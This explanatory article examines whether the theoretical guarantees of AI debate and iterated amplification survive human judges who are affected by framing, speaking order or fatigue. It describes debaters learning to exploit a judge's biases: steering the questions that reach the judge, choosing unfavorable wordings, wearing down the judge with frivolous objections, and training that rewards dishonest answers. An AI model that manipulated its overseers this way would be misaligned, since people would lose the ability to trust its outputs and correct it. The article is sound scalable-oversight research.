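# Do the guarantees of AI debate and iterated amplification hold when the human judge is inconsistent?

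## How debate and amplification use a human judge

AI safety via debate and iterated amplification are two methods for training AI systems on questions too hard for a person to check directly. Researchers at OpenAI proposed both in 2018 as part of scalable oversight, the study of how people with limited time and knowledge can supervise systems that outperform them. Both methods reduce a hard question, step by step, to parts small enough for a person to judge. For several versions of these methods, theorists have proved that a few of these judgments can lead to the right answer to the original question.

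People usually train a model on human judgment by demonstrating a task or rating attempts at it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks where neither works, such as setting economic policy or designing a transit system. People cannot demonstrate how to design a better transit system than humans can, and a rater may miss the flaws in a proposed plan. Waiting ten years to see how the trains run would give a reliable but very slow training signal. Short-term proxies are faster, but a model trained hard on user-reported satisfaction, for instance, may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

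### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game between two AI systems, with a person as judge:

1. Both systems see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. One side's win is the other's loss, and each system trains to make its own win as likely as possible.

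The judge can simply be told to favor whichever side said the most useful true thing. The debate exists to produce a training signal, so once training is over, a developer can stop after step 2 and use the answer.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of deciding where to go on vacation. One system, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side resigns because it expects that no further statement will change the judge's mind. The judge may well have changed sides at every turn, which the method allows because only the final verdict counts.

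If Alice drops Alaska halfway through the debate and proposes Hawaii, she concedes that Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska, and she loses. This rule keeps debates short. The full case for an answer is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but a debate follows only the branch that strong opponents think is most worth arguing about. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. A novice cannot tell whether an expert's opening move was good, but can watch two experts play the game out and count the score.

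Debate rests on the central claim of "AI safety via debate", that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds, a dishonest answer loses to a good rebuttal, so training a system to win encourages honesty. "AI safety via debate" treats the claim as empirical and reports a small first test. Two debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed one at a time. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false digit that it had to name in advance. From six random pixels, the classifier recognized 59.4% of digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

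That judge was a network whose weights stayed frozen during the game, so it always gave the same pixels the same scores. The experiment is therefore evidence about debate with a perfectly consistent judge. For human judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the result stated in its title, from an experiment designed to rule out judges who already knew the answer. It also warns that people rely on prior beliefs and intuitions, which advanced AI systems may learn to exploit. Its result is about whether judges end up closer to the truth, and a group of judges can improve in that respect while individual verdicts still shift with how a debater presents the case.

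### DEBATE = PSPACE

To study what debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a function H that takes a question and a series of statements and returns one bit, yes or no. H has to run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Complexity theorists usually use polynomial time as a stand-in for "feasible".

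Suppose there is no debate and H answers the question q alone. It can then handle the class P, the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. Let one system offer a statement x for H to check, and the reach grows to NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check even where they are hard to find. With a second system replying, Alice has a winning case if there is some x such that, for every reply y that Bob could make, H(q, x, y) = 1. Each further statement adds a layer to the formula:

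$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2\, \forall x_3 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots) = 1$$

Here ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every", so the formula describes best play by both sides in turn. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class of problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. This class includes perfect play in Go with a turn limit. The slogan for this result is DEBATE = PSPACE. The proof takes two lines because textbooks already characterize PSPACE by this formula.

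The theorem requires debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy rather than a forecast. It also requires H to be a function, with exactly one value for each input. H must have a definite verdict even on debates that never take place, because "for every reply y" includes replies that Bob never makes. Whether Alice's opening move is best depends on those verdicts.

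### Down to a single number

Counting primes shows how a debate can narrow a large claim to one that is trivial to check. Suppose Alice claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. She must split her count between the two halves of the range, and she claims five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, because two correct counts would add up to the correct total. Bob disputes the lower half, where the only primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7. Alice then claims three primes up to 5, which is correct, and two from 6 to 10, which is wrong. Bob disputes the second count. Alice splits it into one prime from 6 to 8 and one from 9 to 10. Bob disputes the latter, and Alice has to name the prime. She says 9. The judge notices that 9 is 3 times 3, so Bob wins.

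The judge has done a few additions and checked one number. Doubling the range adds one round, so a debate about the primes up to a billion takes about thirty rounds. If Alice had told the truth at the start, her claims about both halves would also have been true at every round, and Bob would have had nothing to attack.

This kind of split is called a *decomposition*. It divides a claim into subclaims whose answers determine the answer to the claim. A *leaf query* is the question at the bottom, small enough for the judge to decide directly. Leaf queries need not be mathematical. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate over a large change to a software project. The reviewing system objects that one function returns a wrong value, the coding system traces through the function, and the dispute moves to a library call and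 then to the library's documentation. It ends on the question of which version of the library is running in production, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

Ordinary language is more ambiguous than arithmetic, and dishonest debaters can exploit this. *Writeup*, a progress report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on debates between people about physics puzzles, found that dishonest debaters made vague claims and, once challenged, gave them whichever meaning suited the moment. The same problem arises in the prime debate if Alice says "between 5 and 10" instead of the earlier "from 6 to 10". If the phrase includes 5, her subclaim of "two primes between 5 and 10" is true because 5 and 7 are prime, but the halves overlap and the total no longer follows. If it excludes 5, the total follows, but the subclaim is false because only 7 is prime. Alice would like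 to keep both readings open until Bob has chosen what to challenge.

Barnes and colleagues' remedy is *cross-examination*. Bob may question a separate copy of Alice from the point when she made the claim, and show the answer to the judge. The copy does not know which part of the argument Bob plans to attack, so it cannot tailor its reply. With language models, the developer can easily do this by running the model again with the later messages deleted. In the idealized setting, cross-examination expands the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Cross-examination holds the debaters to their earlier answers but does not make the judge's verdicts consistent.

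### The judge as an oracle

H was an algorithm, and human judgment does not come as code. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, therefore modeled the judge as an *oracle*, a black box that returns an answer to any query in a single step. In symbols it is a function

$$\mathcal{O}: \{0,1\}^l \to \{0,1\}$$

from strings of l bits to yes or no. A *query* is the exact text that reaches the judge, wording and accompanying material included. The change has mathematical consequences. By a classic theorem, a single untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier of any true answer in PSPACE, but that theorem fails once the computation may call an arbitrary black box. Competition between two provers gets around the failure.

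The oracle is part of a larger procedure, M. One example of M is a plan in plain English for reviewing the research on caffeine and learning: search for studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, then run the statistics on the rest. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgment, so that step calls the oracle. Carrying out the whole plan by hand could take many such calls. In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out the entire run of M, with a predicted human verdict at every call, and Bob identifies one step as wrong. The judge checks only that step, which takes at most one query, so the number of human judgments stays constant however long M runs.

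The debaters also consult the oracle, but their calls represent what a model has learned about how people judge and require no human time. Bob wins by finding a step where the verdict Alice predicts differs from the one the judge would give, so his strategy depends on predicting the judge correctly.

A debate protocol succeeds if it guarantees *completeness*, meaning an honest debater with a true claim can win, and *soundness*, meaning a debater with a false claim can be beaten. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras quantify these guarantees with two probabilities, c above one half and s below it. If the correct answer is yes, an honest Alice persuades the verifier with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. If the correct answer is no, an honest Bob keeps her probability of doing so at or below s, whatever Alice does. With a deterministic oracle, c is 1 and s is 0, so the honest side always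 wins. They also cover an oracle that answers at random, with a fixed probability of yes for each query.

In those definitions, the correct answer is whatever M outputs when the oracle answers M's queries. The definitions include no separate standard of truth, so the oracle's answers help define what the debate has to find. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) observe in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that all earlier theory of debate treats human judgment as a black-box oracle, and they prove their own guarantees in the same model.

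Writing out a full run of M is sometimes impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model may use learned shortcuts to reach an answer in far fewer steps than a person would need to follow the reasoning. Recursive debate expands only the parts in dispute, as in the prime example.

Debate has its own weakness, the *obfuscated arguments* problem, which Barnes and Christiano encountered while testing debates with people and describe in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that both sides know is flawed, though neither knows where the flaw is. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a huge number known to be composite but very hard to factor. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of the two claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which could also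 factor the number. Much of the later theory, including prover-estimator debate and the protocol of Li and colleagues, aims to stop such arguments from winning.

### Iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, as Christiano and colleagues describe it, a person H answers questions with help from copies of a model X. There is no opponent, unlike in debate. To compare two designs for a transit system, H might ask X which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. H weighs the answers and reaches a verdict, and X is then trained to produce that verdict directly from the original question. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person answering a question with access to a model M. In this notation, amplification repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M).

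At first X answers at random, so it doesn't help the person. X soon learns to answer the simple questions that a person can answer unaided. The person can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones for X, and X learns to answer the harder questions too. As this repeats, the person with X's help stays a little ahead of X alone, and X keeps learning from the person's answers. To save human time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model, H′, to predict how the person splits questions and combines answers, and H′ produces most of the training data.

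Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network. It learned almost as quickly as ordinary training on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls for help with decomposition, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labeled examples. However, a hand-written program took the place of the person, and they say the results provide no evidence about whether people can decompose real questions. As in the digit game, the encouraging results came from a stand-in that was always consistent.

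The ideal behind the loop is HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person has a question-answering machine that replies exactly as that person would if they also had the machine. Each copy of the person can consult further copies, forming a vast tree of people who each do a small piece of the work. Because the definition refers to itself, HCH has a definite answer only where the recursion settles on one. Beth Barnes, on the podcast AXRP (2021), describes how training approaches this ideal. A model first learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. A second model then learns to imitate the person working with the first model, which amounts to a tree of depth two. The process repeats until one model stands in for the whole tree.

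Irving and colleagues came upon debate while trying to understand amplification better. They match debate to games of polynomial length and amplification to recursion of polynomial depth, which are two standard descriptions of PSPACE. In amplification a person has to think of the useful subquestion, while in debate an opponent has a reason to find it. Debate can therefore be much shallower. If the judge can compare any pair of places, two rounds of debate are enough to find the best vacation spot, whereas amplification needs a tree whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of places. The person matters just as much in both. Christiano and colleagues stress that amplification has no external objective, and that what counts as a good answer is implicit in how the person combines the answers to subquestions.

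*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) defines exactly how the answers depend on the judge. It calls a judge function valid if best play leads to exactly one answer for every question. Each valid function therefore determines exactly one complete set of answers, though different functions may determine the same set.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras close their paper by asking whether their results extend to an oracle that is wrong on some queries. But a judge can be wrong and still be a function. Someone who misjudges every caffeine study in the same way every time gives M one definite output for each question, and an honest debater can defend that output even if it is mistaken. An inconsistent judge creates a different problem. Such a judge might call a study flawed when the objection comes first and sound when the defense does, or give verdicts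 that depend on the wording of the question or on the previous study. Under the guarantees, the procedure reaches the answer that the judge's verdicts imply. If those verdicts change, it is unclear which answer the procedure will reach, or whether it will settle on one at all.

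## Which kinds of inconsistency the theorems already allow

A judge can give different verdicts on what looks like the same question for several reasons, and the guarantees of debate cover only some of them. Whether they apply depends on whether the verdict changed because of something in the query (the exact text put to the judge) or something outside it.

A judge deciding whether a study of caffeine and learning has a clear methodological flaw can be inconsistent in several ways. *Random variation* means that the judge reads the same text in the same circumstances but gives different verdicts, for no identifiable reason. In a *framing effect*, the verdict changes with the wording although the content stays the same. The judge might agree that the study "has a clear flaw" and, on a differently worded form, also agree that it "is free of clear flaws". In an *order effect*, the verdict depends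 on the order of the same arguments, such as whether the objection to the study comes before or after the defense of it. In a *history effect*, the verdict depends on something the query leaves out. A mediocre study may look good after a run of terrible ones, or the judge may be tired.

| Kind | What changes the verdict | Where the cause lies | Do the theorems cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Nothing identifiable | Outside the query | Yes, if answers are independent and each query has a fixed probability of yes |
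| Framing effect | Wording or presentation | Inside the query | Yes |
| Order effect | Sequence of the arguments | Inside the query, if the judge's text includes the arguments in sequence | Yes, in that case |
| History effect | Earlier cases, fatigue, learning | Outside the query | No |

### Any function will do

The simplest theorems require only that the oracle give each query exactly one answer. Its answers to similar queries need not agree. "Does this study have a clear flaw?" and "Is this study free of clear flaws?" are different bit strings, so the oracle can answer yes to both.

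The proofs never compare the judge's answers to different forms of the same question. In the simplest protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge answers only the query in the one step of the plan M that Bob challenges, as it is worded there. If Alice knows that the judge says yes to this wording, she predicts yes and wins the challenge, even if the judge would say no to another form of the question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the oracle the same way for prover-estimator debate, with one fixed answer for each question.

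The theorems also allow a fixed prejudice, because a judge who makes the same error on the same text every time is still a legitimate oracle. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias*, however, that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in scalable oversight.

The theorems also allow the verdict to depend on the order of statements within a debate, provided the judge reads the whole debate, as in the original game of Irving and colleagues. Swapping two statements produces a different input, which may have a different verdict.

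For each problem in PSPACE, the proof of DEBATE = PSPACE constructs a judge H for that problem, and best play under that H gives the right answer. Best play under any other H still produces a definite winner, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the winning answer is correct. For example, a judge who always sides with the last speaker is still a well-defined function, but under that judge the last speaker wins whatever the question.

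When a protocol shows the judge only one disputed step, the query does not include the order of the earlier arguments. That order cannot affect a judge who never saw them. But if the judge sat through the whole argument before ruling on the step, the order can still sway the verdict through memory, even though it is not part of the query. Whether the theorem covers an order effect therefore depends partly on how the developer runs the debate.

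### Causes outside the query

The theory makes a special allowance for random variation in the judge's answers, which has its cause outside the query. In the stochastic version of their model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the response to each query is "an independent {0,1}-valued random variable". Each query z thus has a fixed probability of yes, and each time someone asks it, the judge answers yes with that probability, regardless of earlier answers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) states explicitly that the independence extends to repeated instances of the same query.

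The judge's probability of giving a particular answer may vary with the wording of the question. A judge who calls a study flawed 90% of the time under one phrasing and 40% under another still fits the model, but the guarantee then also requires a limit on how much small changes in these probabilities can change the final answer.

History effects break the assumption in two ways. The judge's probability of saying yes can drift, for example from 90% in the morning to 60% by late afternoon. The judge's answers can also depend on one another. If the judge remembers the first answer and repeats it, ten answers give no more information about the underlying probability than one.

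Later work has kept the same restriction. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, models the judge as

$$H : X \to \Delta Y$$

where X is the set of questions, Y the set of answers, and ΔY the set of probability distributions over answers. The question alone fixes the distribution. In a comment on the post, Roger Dearnaley objects that people make more mistakes when they are sick, tired, rushed, stressed or manipulated, and that errors from manipulation may be directed and predictable. A debater's manipulative sentence can be part of the question. The judge's lack of sleep cannot, so H has no way to represent it.

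The proof can fail when the verdict depends on the judge's state as well as the query. The verdict is then O(z, h), where z is the query and h is everything about the judge's state that the query omits. For example, a judge might call a study flawed when fresh and sound when tired. An honest Alice who predicts "flawed" loses if the judge is tired when Bob's challenge arrives, and she loses with "sound" if the judge is fresh. Neither prediction is safe, because the query no longer has one answer or even one fixed probability. Completeness therefore fails even though Alice has made no mistake about the study.

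History can also link debates that the theory treats as separate. Irving and colleagues let debaters use information from past debates and argue that this doesn't change optimal play, because a player in a repeated zero-sum game can do as well by treating each round separately. This argument holds only if the judge starts each debate afresh. If earlier debates affect later verdicts, the payoff from one debate includes its effect on the others. A debater might then gain by wearing out the judge's patience with frivolous objections, so that a sound objection fails in the next debate.

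There are two formal repairs. A developer can attach a log of the earlier cases to the query, which makes the verdict a function of the enlarged text. This works for causes that someone can write down, and M must then specify which log goes with each query. Alternatively, the developer can send each query to a new person drawn at random from a stable pool. The pool's verdict is then an independent draw with a fixed probability, even if each member arrives with a different history. These repairs don't cover the common arrangement in which a few people judge many cases in a row.

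### The computed answer and the true answer

Framing effects can do harm even where the theorem holds, because the theorem guarantees only the answer that follows from the judge's verdicts, and those verdicts may be false. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* states the aim as producing the same training incentives as unlimited human judgment. Irving accordingly splits the case for safety into two parts. The first is the assumption that M would give a safe answer if the person really answered every call. The second is a protocol that reaches M's answer while skipping most of the calls. The debate theorems establish the second part and assume the first.

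Legal contracts show how the two answers can differ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use them as a motivating example because a single character can matter, and misplaced commas have caused multimillion-dollar losses. Suppose Alice correctly claims that no clause in a contract harms her client. Her claim depends on 1,000 leaf queries, one per clause, and every clause must pass.

When the query is worded plainly, the judge correctly passes all 1,000 clauses. For ten of them, though, the verdict depends on the framing. The judge accepts the clause if told that similar clauses caused no dispute in 97 out of 100 contracts, but rejects it if told that they caused a dispute in 3 out of 100. The rules let Bob choose a clause to challenge and write the query.

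Bob has learned how the judge reacts, so he picks one of the ten clauses, uses the unfavorable wording, and wins every time. If he used that wording on a clause picked at random from the 1,000, the true claim would survive 99% of the time. An auditor who tested fifty random clauses in the same wording would have about a 60% chance of finding no errors. The judge's 99% accuracy on random clauses is therefore almost no guide to the outcome of a debate in which the opponent picks the clause.

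In symbols, Alice's claim holds under these rules only if

$$\forall i\; \forall w\; \mathcal{O}(i, w) = 1$$

where i ranges over the clauses and w over the wordings Bob may use. One failing pair makes the formula false. The debate evaluates the formula correctly and returns no. Since the theorem defines the correct answer as the computed one, Bob is, in the formal sense, the honest debater. Nor does the trouble come from skipping queries: a judge who read all 1,000 clauses in Bob's wording would reject ten and reach the same false conclusion.

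Fixing one plain wording in advance removes the second "for every", and Alice wins. Letting Alice choose the wording instead turns that "for every" into "there is", which protects her claim when it is true but can also let her win when it is false. If one clause does harm the client, she needs only one wording that leads the judge to accept it as harmless, so Bob can lose even after pointing to the right clause.

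The same danger appears whenever a debater supplies the argument as well as the answer. In the version of doubly-efficient debate where Alice proposes her own plan and justification, a claim counts as correct if M, using the judge's verdicts, would accept at least one justification for it. Allowing more wordings can only add to the claims that count as correct.

Recursive protocols place a further condition on wording. Li and colleagues require the rule that combines subclaims to give the correct answer for every decomposition it accepts. Suppose the rule accepts two decompositions of the same claim, each of which makes the claim true exactly when all its subclaims are true. They differ only in how they phrase one leaf query, and the judge passes one phrasing and fails the other. If every other subclaim is true, the parent claim would have to be both true and false. The judge is still a legitimate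 oracle, but the decomposition no longer meets the theorem's conditions, so someone has to settle which phrasing counts before the debate starts.

The damage also depends on how the claim combines its parts. Li and colleagues note that a single decisive mistake is much easier to hide in a claim that needs every part to pass than in one that needs only a majority. If Alice needed only 501 of the 1,000 clauses to pass, the ten bad wordings would not change the result.

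### Debaters choose the question

The contract example assumes that Bob can find the judge's weak spots. Irving describes the general problem as a difference between a natural distribution of questions, such as those people normally receive, and the induced distribution, which consists of the questions that reach the judge once the debaters have learned to play well. A judge may be wrong on only a small fraction of the natural questions, while the debaters steer most debates to questions in that fraction. Developers can observe the induced distribution by watching trained debaters, but they still have to assume or establish how often the judge is right on it.

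The digit game of Irving and colleagues gives a small example. When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread fairly widely over the digits. In debate, the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect the cause was a rule that let debaters reveal only nonzero pixels. Under that rule, an honest debater could not show the dark gap that would have ruled out an 8.

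The debaters had full access to the judge, so the clustering is direct evidence that strong players seek out the errors of even a perfectly consistent judge. It is also evidence that steering does not always favor the liar, because the honest side chose pixels too and won most of the games. Alice has no such defense in the contract example, because Bob needs only one rejected clause to win, whatever the judge decides about the other 999.

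The case that debaters can steer human judges so far rests mostly on argument. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect training on human approval to concentrate an AI system's errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They are discussing AI-written alignment research, but a debater trained to win a person's verdict faces the same pressure. Holland and colleagues add that even debaters who make only correct claims may keep some freedom to choose how they frame and order them, and a rule against false statements does not remove that freedom.

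The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls systematic human error "a major problem for the correctness of debate outputs". It lists as an open problem whether a protocol could let one side block queries that exploit human bias. AISI's *Cognitive Science* also calls for experiments with people on how small perturbations affect oversight protocols, a question on which AISI knew of no prior work. The size of the gap between random and steered error rates for human judges is still unknown.

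### Why theorists keep the black box

A more detailed model of the judge may not solve the problem. Complexity theory has powerful techniques for checking an untrusted prover without a second debater, but they rely on examining the internal steps of the computation being checked.

The proof of the classic single-prover theorem for PSPACE starts by turning a logical formula into a polynomial. For two bits x and y, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The verifier can also evaluate the polynomial at numbers other than 0 and 1, such as x = 17. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a prover who lies about the polynomial will almost certainly give a wrong value at a point the verifier picks at random.

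Every step of this needs the formula written out. If the formula includes a call to a human judge, there is no expression to extend, because the judge is an oracle that answers only real queries, whose bits are all 0 or 1. A person can say whether a study is flawed, but nobody can ask them a question whose fortieth bit is 17.

A result *relativizes* if it still holds when all parties have access to the same black box. DEBATE = PSPACE relativizes because its proof uses only the alternation of "there is" and "for every", which stays the same whatever H consults. The classic single-prover theorem does not relativize. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes AISI's alignment team as saying that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. The reason for this rule of thumb is that nobody can write a person's judgment as a formula.

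Li and colleagues reach a similar view, starting from a proof that their protocol is about as efficient as any that can only query the judge. A substantially better protocol would need some other kind of access to the judge. Classical results show how much such access can gain, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that these methods will carry over to people, since one would need to "read the code" of human judgment. They leave open whether some more limited form of access could help. A developer can read the code of a model trained to imitate the judge, but a proof about that model's verdicts would apply to the person only as far as the imitation is accurate.

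Chen and colleagues find two exceptions that work with one prover. One covers oracles that are low-degree polynomials, a form that may suit some databases. The other covers *robust* computations, whose output stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The verifier can then spot-check the answers, and in one version of the protocol the number of checks is proportional to 1/ε, however many oracle calls the computation makes.

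The contract claim is not robust, since one changed answer in 1,000 reverses it. Chen and colleagues report a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient single-prover method can relativize for all computations. Intuitively, if the output depends on every answer, the verifier must check every answer. Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement when people are the oracle, because people make mistakes. They suggest making the computation robust by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Rephrasing helps against a framing effect only if most of the phrasings lead to the right verdict and the debaters do not choose the phrasings.

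Because the theorems treat the judge as a black box, they cover any judge whose verdicts depend only on the query, however strange the pattern. But an oracle is just a list of strings and answers. It doesn't include the fact that would expose Bob's tactic, which is that two strings describe the same clause with the same odds of a dispute. A theorem would need that information from somewhere else to count the judge's rejection as an error.

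## What an order-sensitive judge does to a debate

The debate theorems allow for order effects when the judge reads the whole debate. Whether such a debate "converges" is less clear, because the word has three meanings here:

- *An equilibrium exists.* There is a pair of strategies, one for each debater, that neither debater can improve on alone.
- *Training reaches the equilibrium.* Two systems that learn by playing each other end up at or near those strategies.
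- *The judge's opinion settles.* Within a single debate, further statements eventually stop changing the judge's mind.

If a judge always sides with whoever spoke last, nothing the debaters say affects the result, so any strategies they use are in equilibrium. Training therefore always reaches an equilibrium, even though the judge's opinion never settles.

### Every finite debate has a value

Take a debate with a fixed number of turns and a limit on the length of each statement, so that there are finitely many possible transcripts. Let p(t) be the probability that the judge awards the complete transcript t to Alice. This rule can be as strange as you like. It may favor the last word, the first word or the longer speech. Best play follows from working backward from the end:

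$$V(t) = \begin{cases} p(t) & \text{if the debate is over} \\ \max_s V(t,s) & \text{if Alice speaks next} \\ \min_s V(t,s) & \text{if Bob speaks next} \end{cases}$$

Here (t, s) is the transcript t with the statement s added. If Bob has the last turn, he picks the statement that gives the finished transcript the lowest p. One turn earlier, Alice can work out how Bob would reply to each of her options, so she picks the one that leads to the highest p. Repeating this for every turn, back to the empty transcript, gives the *value* of the debate. Alice can guarantee herself at least this chance of winning, and Bob can prevent her from getting a higher one.

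This procedure, called backward induction, never compares the verdicts on two transcripts that contain the same arguments in different orders, so it works even if the order of arguments affects the verdict. Kovařík and Carey (2019) point out in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* that if the debaters first choose their answers simultaneously, each pair of answers leads to an argument with a known value. Choosing answers is then a game with a table of payoffs, which has an equilibrium if there are finitely many answers and the debaters may randomize.

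However, the value need not favor the truth. If Alice opens under the judge who sides with the last speaker, she wins every debate with an odd number of turns and loses every debate with an even number. The introduction that the judge reads can matter just as much. It is part of every transcript, so changing it changes p and may change the value.

Some of the advantage of speaking last has nothing to do with the judge's psychology. Let Alice and Bob make one statement each, before a judge who ignores the order completely. Alice's chances of winning are:

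| | Bob says B1 | Bob says B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice says A1 | 80% | 30% |
| Alice says A2 | 40% | 70% |

With the same judge and the same statements, Alice does better when she speaks second. If she speaks first, Bob can fit his reply to her statement, so her best choice is A2, which gives her 40%. If Bob speaks first, Alice can fit her reply to his statement, and even his best choice, B2, leaves her with 70%.

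A gap in win rates between speaking orders is not enough to show that the judge has an order effect. In Irving and colleagues' digit game, the judge saw the revealed pixels but not the order in which the debaters revealed them. Even so, with six pixels, the honest side won 87.4% of games when it moved first and 90.4% when the liar did. When the liar did not have to name a false digit in advance, the figures were 67.4% and 81.5%.

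### When the order effect outweighs the truth

Suppose the judge has a real order effect that favors whichever debater speaks last. If the honest debater would win a two-statement debate 60% of the time without this effect, a 15-point effect raises that to 75% when the honest debater speaks last and lowers it to 45% when they speak first. In the second case the dishonest debater wins 55% of the time, and since training reinforces whatever wins, it rewards lying.

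Whether the system learns to give false answers depends on how the format ties answers to speaking order. If Alice always speaks first and can choose either answer, she still does better by being honest. Against an opponent who takes the other side, she wins 45% of the time with the true answer and only 25% with a false one. Speaking first lowers her chances whichever answer she gives, so it does not affect her choice.

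The result is different if the side that says yes to a claim always opens and the side that says no always replies. Saying no then wins 55% of the time when the true answer is yes and 75% of the time when it is no, so a well-trained system learns to deny every claim. This happens whenever the order effect, here 0.15, is larger than the amount by which the true answer's average win rate exceeds one half, here 0.10. If each side opened half the time, the true answer would win 60% of the time on average.

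Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found a gap of this kind among people. Each of 369 participants read one AI-written debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The sides alternated, with three speeches each. When the truthful side spoke first, 63% of participants identified the culprit, but only 41% did when it spoke second. If the two groups count equally, average accuracy was about 2 percentage points above chance, and the speaking order shifted accuracy about 11 points above or below that average.

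The first speaker had the advantage, so a developer who assumed that the last speaker had it would correct in the wrong direction. The size of the effect is uncertain because Liu and colleagues used only four stories, and each story kept the same speaking order throughout. The truthful side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. If the culprits were more obvious in the two stories where the truthful side spoke first, some of the measured advantage comes from the stories rather than the speaking order. In most of the debates, one side also used a deliberate rhetorical trick, although the true and false sides did so equally often.

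AI judges have a similar bias. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that they often favored an answer because of its position, and did so more in debate than in other protocols.

### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey built a model simple enough to prove when honesty wins. In *feature debate*, a world is an endless list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. A question asks for the value of some function f of those features, which is also between 0 and 1. The model makes these assumptions:

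- Both debaters know every feature of the world.
- Each debater answers with a number, and then they take turns revealing one feature at a time. After N rounds the judge has heard 2N arguments.
- The debaters reveal only true values, because the judge could check a feature and punish a lie.
- The judge knows how likely each possible world is and revises that estimate correctly by Bayes' rule, but ignores the fact that the debaters choose their evidence strategically.
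- The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins, and the payoff depends on how much closer it is.
- Chance decides who speaks first.

This judge has no order effects, since the same revealed features lead to the same estimate in any sequence. Kovařík and Carey prove that debate then favors the true answer whenever f depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone and the other cannot hide them from the judge. With N + 1 relevant features, the guarantee fails. The error can then reach the maximum of 1, and on some questions it averages one half.

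Some of the hard questions produce what Kovařík and Carey call *unstable debates*, in which the outcome stays uncertain until the end. A small version of their example has eleven switches, all on. The question is whether an odd number of switches are on, and the true answer is yes. The judge believes that each switch has a 1% chance of being on, so initially gives yes a probability of 10%. When a debater reveals that one switch is on, the judge assumes that the rest are probably off, and the estimate jumps to 91%. Revealing a second switch lowers it to 8%, and revealing a third raises it to 93%.

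With three rounds, the last speaker can always pick the verdict by revealing either another switch, which reverses the judge's opinion, or something irrelevant, which leaves it unchanged. This is true even though the judge reasons flawlessly from each piece of evidence. A human judge who found every new argument surprising would behave in much the same way.

In general, let f_low be the judge's final estimate when the debater who wants a low number speaks last, and f_high the estimate when the debater who wants a high number does. Kovařík and Carey prove that the best answers are exactly those between f_low and f_high, and that

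$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \frac{f_{\text{high}} - f_{\text{low}}}{2}$$

in the worst outcome of best play. This supports a practical warning sign. If reversing the speaking order changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

A small change when the order is reversed does not show that the verdict is right. Suppose the question is whether all eleven switches are on, and they are. The debater who says no spends every turn on irrelevant features, and the honest debater has time to reveal only three switches. The judge stays almost certain that the answer is no, whoever speaks last, so the debate gives the wrong answer in both orders.

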